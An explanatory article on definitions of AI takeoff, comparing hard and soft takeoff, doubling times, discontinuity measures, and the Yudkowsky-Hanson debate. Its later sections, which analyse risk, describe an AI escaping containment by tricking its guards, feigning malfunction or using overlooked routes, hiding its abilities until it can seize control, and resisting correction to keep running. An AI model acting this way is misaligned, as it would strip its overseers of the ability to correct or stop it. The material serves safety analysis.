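# Definitions of AI takeoff and the distinction between hard and soft takeoff

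## What takeoff means and what a definition of it must specify

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI that far exceeds people or transforms the world. More generally, it is the transition from a specified level of AI ability or impact to a specified, much higher one. A hard takeoff is abrupt. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, originally used the term to mean a takeoff too fast for people to correct course. A soft takeoff is gradual and leaves people time to respond while it happens.

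The usual starting level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all cognitive work about as well as people. The usual finishing level is superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Many writers expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain makes the next easier, to take AI from the first level to the second. Diffusion is a separate process, the spread of an existing AI ability into actual use. Because an ability can exist for years before it diffuses, a capability takeoff (in what AI systems can do) may run at a different speed from an impact takeoff (in what AI has changed in the world).

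According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, "FOOM" is more or less a synonym for hard takeoff. The site also says that alignment researchers now rarely use "singularity", which different people have applied to accelerating technology, self-improvement loops and the unknowability of minds far beyond ours.

### Good's explosion and Rostow's take-off

The statistician I. J. Good set out the best-known version of the self-improvement argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good argued that this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine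 is "the last invention that man need ever make" (passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) shows that Good had precursors. In 1949 John von Neumann described a critical level of complexity below which automata can only build simpler automata. Above that level, the process can become "explosive", with each machine building others more complex than itself. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to surpass people. Good's first statement, from 1959, has a lower starting point, a machine merely "good enough" to work on designing a better one.

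"Unquestionably" is too strong for Good's premises. Suppose each generation of machines designs 10 per cent better than the last but takes twice as long to produce its successor. Improvement would never stop, but it would slow down year by year. Whether there is an explosion depends on how much each gain in design ability speeds up the next, and Good's paragraph gives no figure for that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a later paper that starts from the same paragraph, treats the subject as the "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment" and its microeconomics as an open problem. Good's 1965 argument also begins with a machine that already far surpasses everybody, which is roughly where most definitions of takeoff end. His definition therefore leaves out the stretch from human level up to that machine, which is the part people now argue about.

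The word "take-off" was by then familiar in economics. According to Smith's *Historical growth modelling*, the economic historian W. W. Rostow introduced the idea in a 1952 book to describe a rise in the volume and productivity of investment that produces a sustained rise in real income per head. Rostow's *The Five Stages of Growth* (1960) made take-off the third of five stages, after "traditional society" and "the preconditions for take-off" and before "the drive to maturity" and "the age of high mass-consumption". Take-off is the interval in which the old obstacles to steady growth give way and growth becomes an economy's normal condition.

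Rostow's criteria were fairly concrete:

- Investment and savings rise from about 5 per cent of national income to 10 per cent or more.
- A few leading industries grow fast using modern techniques (cotton textiles in Britain, railways in the United States, France and Germany), and their owners put much of the profit back into new plant.
- Farming becomes commercial and much more productive.
- Outside Britain and the countries that Britons settled, a group that treats modernisation as serious political business usually has to gain power first.
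- The whole change takes a decade or two.

The length of a take-off matters to its definition. Rostow (1959), in *The Stages of Economic Growth*, chose an interval of about two decades because an economy needs to show that it can absorb structural shocks and resume growing. Without that evidence, its growth might be only an abortive industrial surge. He also conceded that defining take-off by the 10 per cent investment rate is "essentially tautological". A high investment rate is one result of the transformation, so it does little to explain why growth began to sustain itself.

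Good and Rostow were describing similar loops. Rostow's economy grows by reinvesting profits in factories and equipment, much as Good's machines improve by using their design skill to design better machines. Rostow's idea also met an objection similar to one in the AI debate. Some economists suspected that growth had accelerated gradually, and that it looked like a sudden take-off only because the early record had gaps.

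### The four parts of a definition

Anyone who defines takeoff has to specify the quantity measured, the levels at which takeoff starts and finishes, and the test that separates hard from soft takeoff. The quantity might be scores on tests of ability, world output (the total value of goods and services produced in the world in a year), or the share of work that AI does. The test can be a limit on the time between the two levels, but it can also concern the shape of the path between them, or whether people could still intervene.

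Economic history shows how much depends on these choices. Costa, Kehoe and Raveendranathan (2016), in *The Stages of Economic Growth Revisited*, replaced Rostow's cluster of criteria with a single rule: a country is taking off once it has completed 25 years of at least 1 per cent average annual growth in income per person. They dropped Rostow's word "sustained", because growth that lasts 25 years all too often fails afterwards. Their quantity is real output per working-age person, and both levels are explicit, so anyone with the data can apply the rule. (It includes no test for hard and soft, which economists of development had no need of.)

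Rostow dated the start of take-off in China and India to the 1950s, whereas Costa and colleagues date their take-offs to 1966 and 1970. China's qualifying years, 1941 to 1966, include a world war, a civil war and the Great Leap Forward, but growth in the other years was fast enough to bring the average above 1 per cent. The gap for Britain is wider. Rostow placed the British take-off in the two decades after 1783 and offered 1850 as a rough date for Britain's technological maturity, the end of the following stage. The 25 years that Costa and colleagues use as their British benchmark ended in 1848, so by their definition Britain had only just qualified as taking off when, by Rostow's, it had almost finished the next stage. The sixty-odd years between the dates come from the choice of quantity and levels, not from any dispute about whether Britain industrialised.

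AI takeoff has no agreed record, and the definitions in use are looser than either of these. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the alignment discussion, has a short and widely used definition. It defines takeoff as the process in which an AGI goes from "a certain threshold of capability", often described as human-level, to being superintelligent and "capable enough to control the fate of civilization".

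The quantity being measured is capability, which has no unit. This would be tolerable if systems improved evenly across tasks, but they can be excellent at some and poor at others, so any measure of their overall capability depends on how one weights the tasks.

The starting level is even vaguer, because "human-level" has several meanings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, lists a number of definitions. One is AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Another requires AI to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A third compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and on this measure GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. If takeoff is measured from when AI matches the typical worker rather than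 the best expert, it starts earlier, and the same events count as a longer takeoff.

The wiki wording sets two conditions for the end of takeoff, superintelligence and enough capability to take control, and either could be met without the other. A superintelligent system on an isolated computer, with no money, machinery or allies, might be unable to control much, while a very large number of expert-level systems running power grids, armies and banks might be able to. Because the wording requires both conditions, takeoff ends only when the later one is met. The wording also doesn't specify how to tell when a system is "capable enough".

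The wiki separates hard from soft takeoff mainly by duration, with a hard takeoff lasting minutes to months and a soft one lasting years to decades. But it also describes the increase in capability in a hard takeoff as abrupt and "local", with the AGI gaining power without human control. A five-month takeoff that spread across dozens of companies under constant government supervision would be hard by duration but not by locality or control, and the entry has no rule for deciding which property takes priority.

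The definition has improved, though. A revision history on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for technical alignment research, shows that an earlier version described takeoff as a future point at which AGI becomes "considerably powerful", probably through recursive self-improvement. A point has no duration, so it can't be fast or slow. Editors redefined takeoff as a process and removed the mechanism from the opening sentence. Removing the mechanism was also right because, as AISafety.info observes, a hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement could be gradual or at least begin that way. However, the entry still describes a soft takeoff as an AGI that would "self-improve" over years or decades, which leaves no obvious place for a gradual takeoff in which human engineers do the improving.

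### Takeoff and timelines

In AI discussion, timelines are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, while takeoff concerns what happens from then on and how quickly. A view on one does not imply a view on the other. For example, a person can expect AGI in 2070 and superintelligence a week later.

Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite case. A researcher predicts AGI by 2030, and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be correct, because they are predicting different things. If both are right, AGI arrives early and a slow impact takeoff follows, with fifteen years between the first system and a large change in employment. The capability takeoff could be fast or slow in the meantime.

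To keep such forecasts apart, Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it; its deployment in widely used products; and the onset of measurable effects on society. Diffusion from one stage to the next can take a long time. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But electrification is weak evidence about how long AI will take to diffuse, because software spreads faster than motors and wiring, and a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

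Experts also forecast different dates for ability and deployment. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as ability. This 69-year gap is larger than the ten to fifteen years by which question wording can shift such answers.

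Good's record also illustrates the distinction between timelines and takeoff. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That timeline failed, but its failure does not weaken his argument about what such a machine would set off.

### Doubling times, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Several definitions of takeoff use doubling times, particularly those that measure economic growth. A quantity that doubles in $T$ years grows by $2^{1/T}-1$ a year, so doubling in 1, 2, 4 and 8 years means annual growth of 100, 41, 19 and 9 per cent. By comparison, Costa and colleagues find that income per person in the United States has followed a trend of 1.8 per cent a year since 1875, which doubles it about every 39 years. Their threshold for an economic take-off is growth of 1 per cent a year for 25 years. At that rate, income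 doubles in about 70 years and rises by only 28 per cent in 25.

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant. It is hyperbolic when the doubling time shrinks fast enough, as the quantity grows, for infinitely many doublings to fit into a finite time. The table shows two quantities that start at 1 and take eight years to double for the first time. In the hyperbolic case, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

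| Size reached | Exponential: year | Exponential: time for this doubling | Hyperbolic: year | Hyperbolic: time for this doubling | Hyperbolic: annual growth rate over this doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 8 | 8 years | 8 | 8 years | 9% |
| 4 | 16 | 8 years | 12 | 4 years | 19% |
| 8 | 24 | 8 years | 14 | 2 years | 41% |
| 16 | 32 | 8 years | 15 | 1 year | 100% |
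| 32 | 40 | 8 years | 15.5 | 6 months | 300% |

In exponential growth, the quantity $y$ grows by a fixed percentage each year, so $dy/dt = ky$. In the hyperbolic column, that percentage rises in proportion to $y$, which gives $dy/dt = ky^2$ and, with these numbers, $y = 16/(16-t)$. This is one form that Good's loop could take, with better machines raising the rate at which machines improve. The formula goes to infinity at year 16, which no real quantity can do, so a shortage of something (energy, materials, time for experiments) would have to slow the growth first.

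The two columns have the same figures for year 0 and year 8, so those figures alone cannot distinguish them. The measured length of a takeoff also depends heavily on the starting level. On the hyperbolic curve, growth to size 32 takes fifteen and a half years from size 1 but only eighteen months from size 8, with no jump anywhere. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects a path of roughly this kind and calls it a "slow takeoff", though it ends in hyperbolic growth and Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely.

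## Hard and soft takeoff defined by elapsed time and room to intervene

Alignment researchers first defined hard takeoff by a time limit. Later authors changed the limit, and some also based the definition on whether people can still intervene during the takeoff.

### Time limits from 1998 to 2017

Parts of the idea are older than the term. In September 1998, on a mailing list for Extropians (a movement that hoped to overcome human limits through technology), Yudkowsky wrote that enhancing human intelligence has a "relatively long takeoff time", because technology has to improve the mind and the mind then has to improve the technology, whereas an AI could improve itself in one step. Another message from 1998 contains an early argument that a self-improving AI would move in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain in intelligence either produces enough efficiency to sustain the process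 or doesn't. The writer allowed that a slow machine might let people watch the snap "in slow motion", so abruptness did not yet imply a short elapsed time. In August 1999 Yudkowsky added that the whole thing would be over "before anyone has time to panic".

The earliest documented definition of "hard takeoff" appears to date from June 2001. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length plan for designing benevolent AI, defines it as a mind's transition from "prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence" to "strong transhumanity or superintelligence" over days or hours. A table earlier in the document gives "weeks or hours", so a three-week takeoff is hard by the table but not by the glossary. The table contrasts hard takeoff with "slow takeoff", which lasts months or years and reaches only "transhumanity", a mind beyond the human level. "Soft" was in use by April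 2002, when a fellow mailing-list member, in an exchange with Yudkowsky, recalled people discussing "soft takeoff, hard takeoff" at a conference called Extro-5.

The 2001 table contrasts cautious forecasting with cautious engineering. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should cautiously assume half the expected traffic, but the bridge's engineer should assume ten times as much as expected, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky treated hard takeoff as the engineer's kind of assumption, a condition that a safe design has to withstand, although he also thought it the most likely outcome. In the row on whether anyone could stop the AI, cautious forecasters assume that somebody can always pull the plug on the first version, while cautious designers assume that they must get it right the first time.

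Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a blog post from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, gives no time limit. The day before, Yudkowsky had given a rough one of weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. In *Hard Takeoff* he declined to predict the path, because insights, bottlenecks and windfalls would disturb any curve, and made only the qualitative prediction that AI would "go FOOM". Under the post he added something close to a relative definition, writing that an AI's progress would miss the "human timescale" and seem to people either stuck or explosively fast.

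In one of the windfalls Yudkowsky described, an AI takes over a large number of poorly defended computers. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might bring only ten times the speed. An AI with fifty years of improvements to make to itself would then finish them in five, which is still a soft takeoff by most time limits. The takeoff would be hard only if the AI used the extra speed to become faster still. He compared this feedback to a uranium pile, which can go from subcritical to supercritical when someone adds more uranium, even though each atom behaves as it did before.

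One reader asked Yudkowsky how he could rule out a six-month takeoff if he couldn't make quantitative predictions. He replied that a person can judge a target to be small without calculating the exact path towards it, as with an asteroid that must pass through a narrow region of space to hit Earth. That reply is fair if the target really is small. Another reader pointed out that $m$ can take any value in the post's equation for compound growth, $dy/dt = my$. With $m = 0.5$ per year, a thousandfold increase takes about fourteen years, but with $m = 0.5$ per day, it takes two weeks. Self-improvement can follow the equation at either speed, so the equation can't show that a human timescale is unlikely without an estimate of $m$.

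In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced hard and soft takeoff with three classes based on elapsed time. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Bostrom measures from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. This endpoint is higher than in most definitions, so the same events count as a longer takeoff. The classes have a gap, since a five-week takeoff is too long for "days" and too short for "months". Bostrom expected a slow takeoff to give governments and other institutions time to react and to let developers test more powerful systems step by step.

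The LessWrong wiki draws the line between hard and soft takeoff between months and years. It says a takeoff might be soft because the learning algorithm needs more than the available hardware can deliver, or because the AI has to learn from events in the world, which happen at their own pace. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) sets a shorter limit for a hard takeoff, which takes minutes, hours or days, while a soft one takes perhaps "many months or years", with no precise boundary between them.

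### An eight-month takeoff

Suppose that an AI reaches human level in January and superintelligence in September.

| Definition | Hard or fast | Soft or slow | Eight months counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 table | Weeks or hours | Months or years | Slow |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Weeks or hours | Years or decades | Neither |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Minutes to days | Decades or centuries | Moderate |
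| LessWrong wiki | Minutes to months | Years or decades | Hard |
| Sarma, 2017 | Minutes to days | Many months or years | Soft, if eight is "many" |

Two people could agree on every event between January and September but disagree about whether the takeoff was hard, because they set different time limits for a hard takeoff or measure from different starting points. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the process that Yudkowsky expects could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. That range runs from Bostrom's fast class well into his moderate class.

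None of the limits comes with a calculation of how long people need to respond, but some responses have a known pace. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments of AI would be too slow if transformative abilities emerged in the late 2020s. An assessment on the same date every year would have a one-in-three chance of missing an eight-month takeoff completely. An agency that relied on it might reasonably classify such a takeoff as hard, whereas engineers who checked the system every morning would have more than two hundred chances to notice a problem.

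### Intervention as the test

Sarma explains that the distinction matters in practice because people may have opportunities to intervene in a soft takeoff if the first systems have design flaws. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) defines a hard takeoff as one that proceeds rapidly, "with no opportunity for human intervention", and a soft takeoff as one that proceeds slowly and permits significant intervention.

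Barrett and Baum's model is a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out how a system such as a nuclear power plant could fail. The accident goes at the top, with the events that could produce it underneath. Logical gates join the events. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one. In Barrett and Baum's tree, the accident is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, and it happens only if six conditions all hold: self-improving AI can reach superintelligence, somebody builds a "seed AI" that can start the process, containment fails, human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it.

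Barrett and Baum discuss takeoff under containment, which they divide into limits that stop a takeoff and barriers that keep a finished superintelligence from gaining enough advantage to dominate the world. They first write that containment fails if either kind fails, then restate this as if both must fail. Only the restatement fits their definition, because a superintelligence that stays behind its barriers has not gained that advantage.

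The limits on takeoff fail if either a hard or a soft takeoff gets past them. Barrett and Baum divide both branches by the same causes, drawing on Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015).

| Cause | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware quantity | The AI spreads quickly onto plentiful existing hardware | The AI gradually acquires more hardware |
| Hardware quality | The AI rapidly develops faster hardware | The AI gradually develops faster hardware |
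| Software quality | The AI rapidly develops smarter software | The AI gradually develops smarter software |

Knowing the cause of a takeoff is therefore not enough to classify it. Hardware quantity may be an exception. Barrett and Baum mention the argument that an AI able to get more hardware than its designers intended could probably get much of the world's hardware at once, which would make the takeoff hard.

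In the model, the type of takeoff determines which safety measures can work. Enhancing human abilities, perhaps by connecting brains to computers, might let people keep up with a soft takeoff, but a hard one would be too fast even for enhanced people. Trainers could shape an AI's goals during a soft takeoff by rewarding and punishing it. In a hard takeoff they wouldn't have time, and people would depend on safety measures built in before launch. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities into the model, so it can't measure how much more dangerous a hard takeoff is.

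Barrett and Baum treat hard and soft as the only two types of takeoff, but each definition combines a speed with a degree of human control. Neither covers a rapid takeoff that people can stop or a slow one that they can't.

### When time and intervention come apart

Take a company whose AI needs two years to go from human level to superintelligence, without anyone outside noticing. The wiki's limits make this a soft takeoff, and Bostrom's make it moderate. Governments and rival companies nevertheless have no chance to intervene, because they don't know that anything is happening. The company's own staff do have a chance, unless the AI hides its abilities from them as well. (One reader of *Hard Takeoff* expected exactly that. Even if takeoff lasted six months, the reader thought, the AI could probably stay hidden until it was ready to take control very suddenly.)

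Any definition based on intervention has to name the people who might intervene, because insiders and outsiders are likely to have very different information. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading AI companies can directly track how much of their research AI is doing, while outsiders would have to infer it from indirect signals, which is far less reliable.

People can also gradually lose the ability to intervene, even if everyone sees it coming. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a scenario in which society hands more and more decisions to AGIs because they do most jobs better than people. The AGIs then become harder to replace, even if they stop being subservient.

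In the reverse case, an AI in a sealed data centre goes from human level to superintelligence in two weeks, but its operators can cut the power at any moment. The wiki and Yudkowsky's 2001 table both count this as a hard takeoff, despite the room to intervene. If the operators cut the power after a week, study the system for three years and then let it continue, the takeoff lasts more than three years and becomes soft by the wiki's limits. So the length of a takeoff depends partly on what people do during it, and nobody can classify it by elapsed time until it is over.

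But the switch has to keep working as the AI improves. Barrett and Baum take from Bostrom several ways a superintelligence might escape containment. It could persuade or trick its guards, use a route to the outside world that the designers had overlooked, or pretend to malfunction so that someone temporarily lifts the containment. A switch that is reliable against a human-level system on the first day may be useless by the thirteenth. The operators also need to recognize in time that they have a reason to use the switch, which can be hard even with unsophisticated software. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of the 2010 stock market "flash crash", to which rapid automated trading contributed.

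Measuring the time between when a given group of people can first see that something is wrong and when the AI can first prevent them from correcting it can make the intervention test more precise. If this interval lasts $W$ weeks, and each round of finding a fault, fixing it and testing the result takes $c$ weeks, people can complete at most $W/c$ rounds, rounded down. Suppose a round takes six weeks. An eight-month takeoff allows five rounds if faults are visible from the start and the AI can't resist until the end. Outsiders get no rounds in the unnoticed two-year takeoff. The two-week takeoff also allows none while the AI is running, but the operators can use the switch to gain as many weeks as they like.

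### Why a hard takeoff makes alignment harder

Alexander argues that if takeoff is fast, researchers need a working theory of alignment in advance because they won't be able to learn by trial and error, whereas if it is slow, they don't have to get everything right beforehand. His argument depends on several premises, some better supported than others.

1. The first very capable AI systems will probably have flawed goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the view that every moral theory proposed so far would have undesirable results if a superintelligent machine put it into practice. A machine told to satisfy people's preferences, for example, might alter their brains so that they wanted things that were easy to provide. Even with a sound theory, programmers could make mistakes in carrying it out.

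2. Some flaws will appear only as a system becomes more capable. If tests on human-level systems revealed every flaw, developers could remove them all before takeoff, and its speed would matter much less. Yudkowsky's 2001 plan assumes that an AI's goals must survive drastic changes in its intelligence and design. He adopted this as a cautious assumption and had no evidence from real systems of that kind, but developers who rejected it would need some reason to trust that tests on a weaker system carry over to a stronger one.

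3. Above some level of ability, a system with flawed goals will be able to resist correction, and will do so. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise the usual reason: a system can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running and has more resources. This premise fails if developers can build systems that reliably accept correction. The willingness to be corrected would then be one more property that they had to get right before the system was strong enough to resist.

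4. Correcting a system takes time, and the time doesn't shrink as takeoff speeds up. This is the most doubtful premise, because AI could do much of the work. If it accelerated safety research as much as it accelerated everything else, a two-week takeoff might contain as many rounds of correction as a two-year one. But people would then be relying on AI to check AI at the very stage when they were least sure of its goals.

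5. Practice before takeoff doesn't make up for the practice lost during it. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* thought that it might. Yudkowsky expected the real acceleration to begin only once an AI could do AI theory, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook, and the reader replied that this could give people years or decades of warning. Those years would be valuable for finding any flaw that weaker systems also have. They would not help much with flaws that appear only later.

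If the premises hold, a shorter takeoff allows fewer trials, and a takeoff that is hard in Barrett and Baum's sense allows none after it begins. Still, a step that would make takeoff softer may not be worth taking. Barrett and Baum cite the suggestion that an earlier seed AI would probably have a softer takeoff because it would have worse hardware and programming tools. But building it earlier would also leave less time beforehand to design it safely. Extra time during takeoff is useful only if developers use it to find and fix faults, and a race between rival projects could use it up.

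### Sarma's case for a hard takeoff

Sarma concludes that a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one, contrary to the usual preference, if developers have designed the first systems correctly, so that they share human values and keep their goals as they improve. Sarma defines takeoff speed as the speed of the capability takeoff, which the impact takeoff need not match. A more intelligent system would act with more information, insight and skill, but people imagine massive disruption because the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests a physical explosion. The argument also assumes, though Sarma doesn't say so, that moderately capable AI would spend months or years making clumsy changes in a soft takeoff, but only days in a hard one.

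Sarma's claim is conditional on a correct design, and the argument from lost trials is about how likely a correct design is, so they could both be true. Choosing between the two kinds of takeoff requires combining them. Suppose that a clumsy soft takeoff does 1 unit of harm, a smooth hard takeoff does none, and a catastrophe does 1,000. The hard takeoff is then the better choice only if it raises the probability of catastrophe by less than about a tenth of a percentage point. These figures are invented, but whenever catastrophe is far worse than disruption, even a small increase in its probability will outweigh the benefit of a smoother transition.

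Correct design might not prevent disruption either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Forethought expects such a period to bring important, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, on matters such as new weapons of mass destruction and digital beings that deserve moral consideration. It argues that people can't always leave these decisions to future AI systems. Even with excellent advice from an AI, people would still need time to argue about the decisions they have to make themselves.

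Sarma could answer that a well-designed superintelligence would recognise this and delay changes until people were ready for them. A system that gains intelligence rapidly does not have to act rapidly. However, the superintelligence would also have to restrain any other AI project that was forcing the pace, and Sarma does not assume that there is only one system. Several systems, each faithful to a different owner, could still push one another into rapid change. Scarcity, which Sarma also discusses, makes this more likely. If two people each want an apple and there is only one, they may well quarrel even when a perfectly designed AI is handing it out.

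## Speed, continuity and one project's lead as separate properties

A takeoff can produce one superintelligence or several, and its length does not determine which. Yudkowsky's idea of a hard takeoff combines three claims: AI passes from human level to superintelligence quickly, the transition breaks with the trend of earlier progress, and it happens inside one project, whose system outstrips everyone else's.

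The three properties matter for different reasons. A faster takeoff gives people fewer chances to correct mistakes. A break with the trend deprives them of warning, because anyone extrapolating from past progress would have expected a weaker system. A single project's lead concentrates power in whoever controls the project, if anyone does. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that without such a lead, people would have many chances to influence the outcome, but it would depend mostly on political and economic competition, and nobody would be in overall control.

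### Measuring a break with the trend

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, says a discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what people would expect from extrapolating past progress. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years by which the advance came early.

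Suppose that a measure stands at $y_0$ and that, $t$ years later, an advance takes it to $y_1$. If earlier progress was linear, at $r$ units a year, the size of the discontinuity in years is

$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - t.$$

If earlier progress was exponential, at a continuous growth rate $g$, it is

$$D = \frac{\ln(y_1/y_0)}{g} - t.$$

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example with linear progress. A technology had been improving by two units a year, reached 600 units five years ago, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then makes the century's expected progress all at once, the discontinuity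 is zero, because the technology has only caught up with its trend.

Nuclear weapons are the standard historical example of a discontinuity. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, while the best explosive of 1945 was 4,500 times as effective. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump in explosive power per kilogram at about 7,000 years of progress if earlier progress was exponential, and more than 3,000 years if it was linear.

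The atomic bomb was seven millennia ahead of trend in explosive power per kilogram, but perhaps no advance in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 with development costs spread over the first nine bombs. A ton of actual TNT cost about $10,400, though the comparison is rough because that figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. A prediction of discontinuous AI progress therefore needs to specify the measure. A new system might be far more capable than any before it but cost so much to run that the work done per dollar barely improves.

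The choice of trend can matter as much. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in earlier ship sizes, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Two AI forecasters could easily disagree in the same way about whether an advance was a discontinuity, if one expected exponential growth and the other hyperbolic growth.

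Measuring jumps in years of prior progress also sets a very high bar for fast-moving technologies. If a quantity already doubles every four months, a ten-year jump means thirty doublings, or about a billionfold increase. AI progress could therefore shock almost everybody and still fall below AI Impacts' lower threshold of ten years.

AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends for such jumps and found ten events that clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition up to 2012, had no jump of more than ten years, but both series end before modern language models and so are weak evidence about AGI. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AGI was an exception to the low general rate,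 but treated the question as open.

### Why this is not mathematical continuity

In mathematics, a function is continuous if a small enough change in the input always produces only a small change in the output. *Continuity Assumptions* contrasts the Heaviside step function, which jumps from one value to another at a single point, with a cliff that looks like a step from a distance but is continuous, however steep it is.

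By that standard, nearly every takeoff would be continuous. An AI that went from human level to superintelligence in one minute could still pass through every level in between, and Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* notes that a continuous function can model even a hard takeoff. Conversely, the AI systems that companies have released form a set of separate points, no matter how steady the trend. The relevant question in the takeoff debate is whether the next system will be roughly as capable as the earlier ones would lead people to expect.

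An intelligence explosion is not strictly a discontinuity. AI Impacts notes that each step in the feedback loop might be only a little faster than the one before, though if growth sped up enough, it would look much like a discontinuity to people living through it.

Two different analogies from nuclear physics have caused some confusion here. One is Yudkowsky's comparison with a uranium pile, which goes supercritical inside one device, and engineers who know the critical mass can predict it. The other is the 4,500-fold jump in the power of weapons, which is a break in the history of a technology. Grace points out that the two are unrelated, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

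### Three capability curves

The three properties don't have to occur together. For example, suppose AI capability has a scale on which the best human-level system scores 1 and superintelligence begins at 64, six doublings higher.

| Path | How capability grows | Time from 1 to 64 | Break with the earlier trend | Second-best project when the first reaches 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick but smooth | Doubles every month, as it has for years | 6 months | None | 51 (ten days behind) |
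| Slow with one jump | Doubles every four years, except for one eightfold jump that all projects make together | 12 years | 12 years of progress at once | 45 (two years behind) |
| Quick with one leader | One project switches from doubling every year to doubling every month, while the rest continue as before | 6 months | 5½ years ahead of trend, with no single jump | 1.4 |

The first and third paths take equally long, so a definition based on elapsed time can't distinguish them, although one ends with many superintelligent systems and the other with a single one. The second path is the slowest and the only one with a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' threshold. On the third path, the leader's growth rate changes abruptly, but its capability never jumps. If outsiders measured that capability every month, each new score would at first be only eleven months ahead of the old trend, and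 by the third or fourth score they would probably have concluded that the trend had changed.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on one project's lead

The longest argument about the third claim is between Yudkowsky and Hanson, and began on a blog in 2008. *New report*, Yudkowsky's later announcement of his paper on the economics of intelligence explosions, distinguishes a "local" FOOM, in one project, from a "global" FOOM of the whole economy. Hanson objected to the local kind. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* records the motion of their in-person debate, which was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did.

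In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky begins by distinguishing between enlarging a mind and adding more minds. A person has around four times the cranial volume of a chimpanzee, but four chimpanzees can't do a person's job. Similarly, he argues, one scientist who has read all of a field's papers and can connect their contents directly would outperform a thousand scientists who have split the reading and talk to one another. If that holds for AI, a project may gain more by putting more hardware into a single coherent system than a community gains by recruiting more members.

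The hardware could also arrive very quickly. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, and Yudkowsky compares this with a hypothetical AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. He also sees a hint of a threshold in the fact that people differ only slightly from chimpanzees in anatomy but achieve enormously more, though he calls this only a light suggestion. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the things people are now so good at, so engineers who aim at them directly might pass through many intermediate stages. It adds that language and the sharing of inventions may explain human success better than individual intelligence does, in which case the evidence supports Hanson's emphasis on communities over Yudkowsky's emphasis on a single mind.

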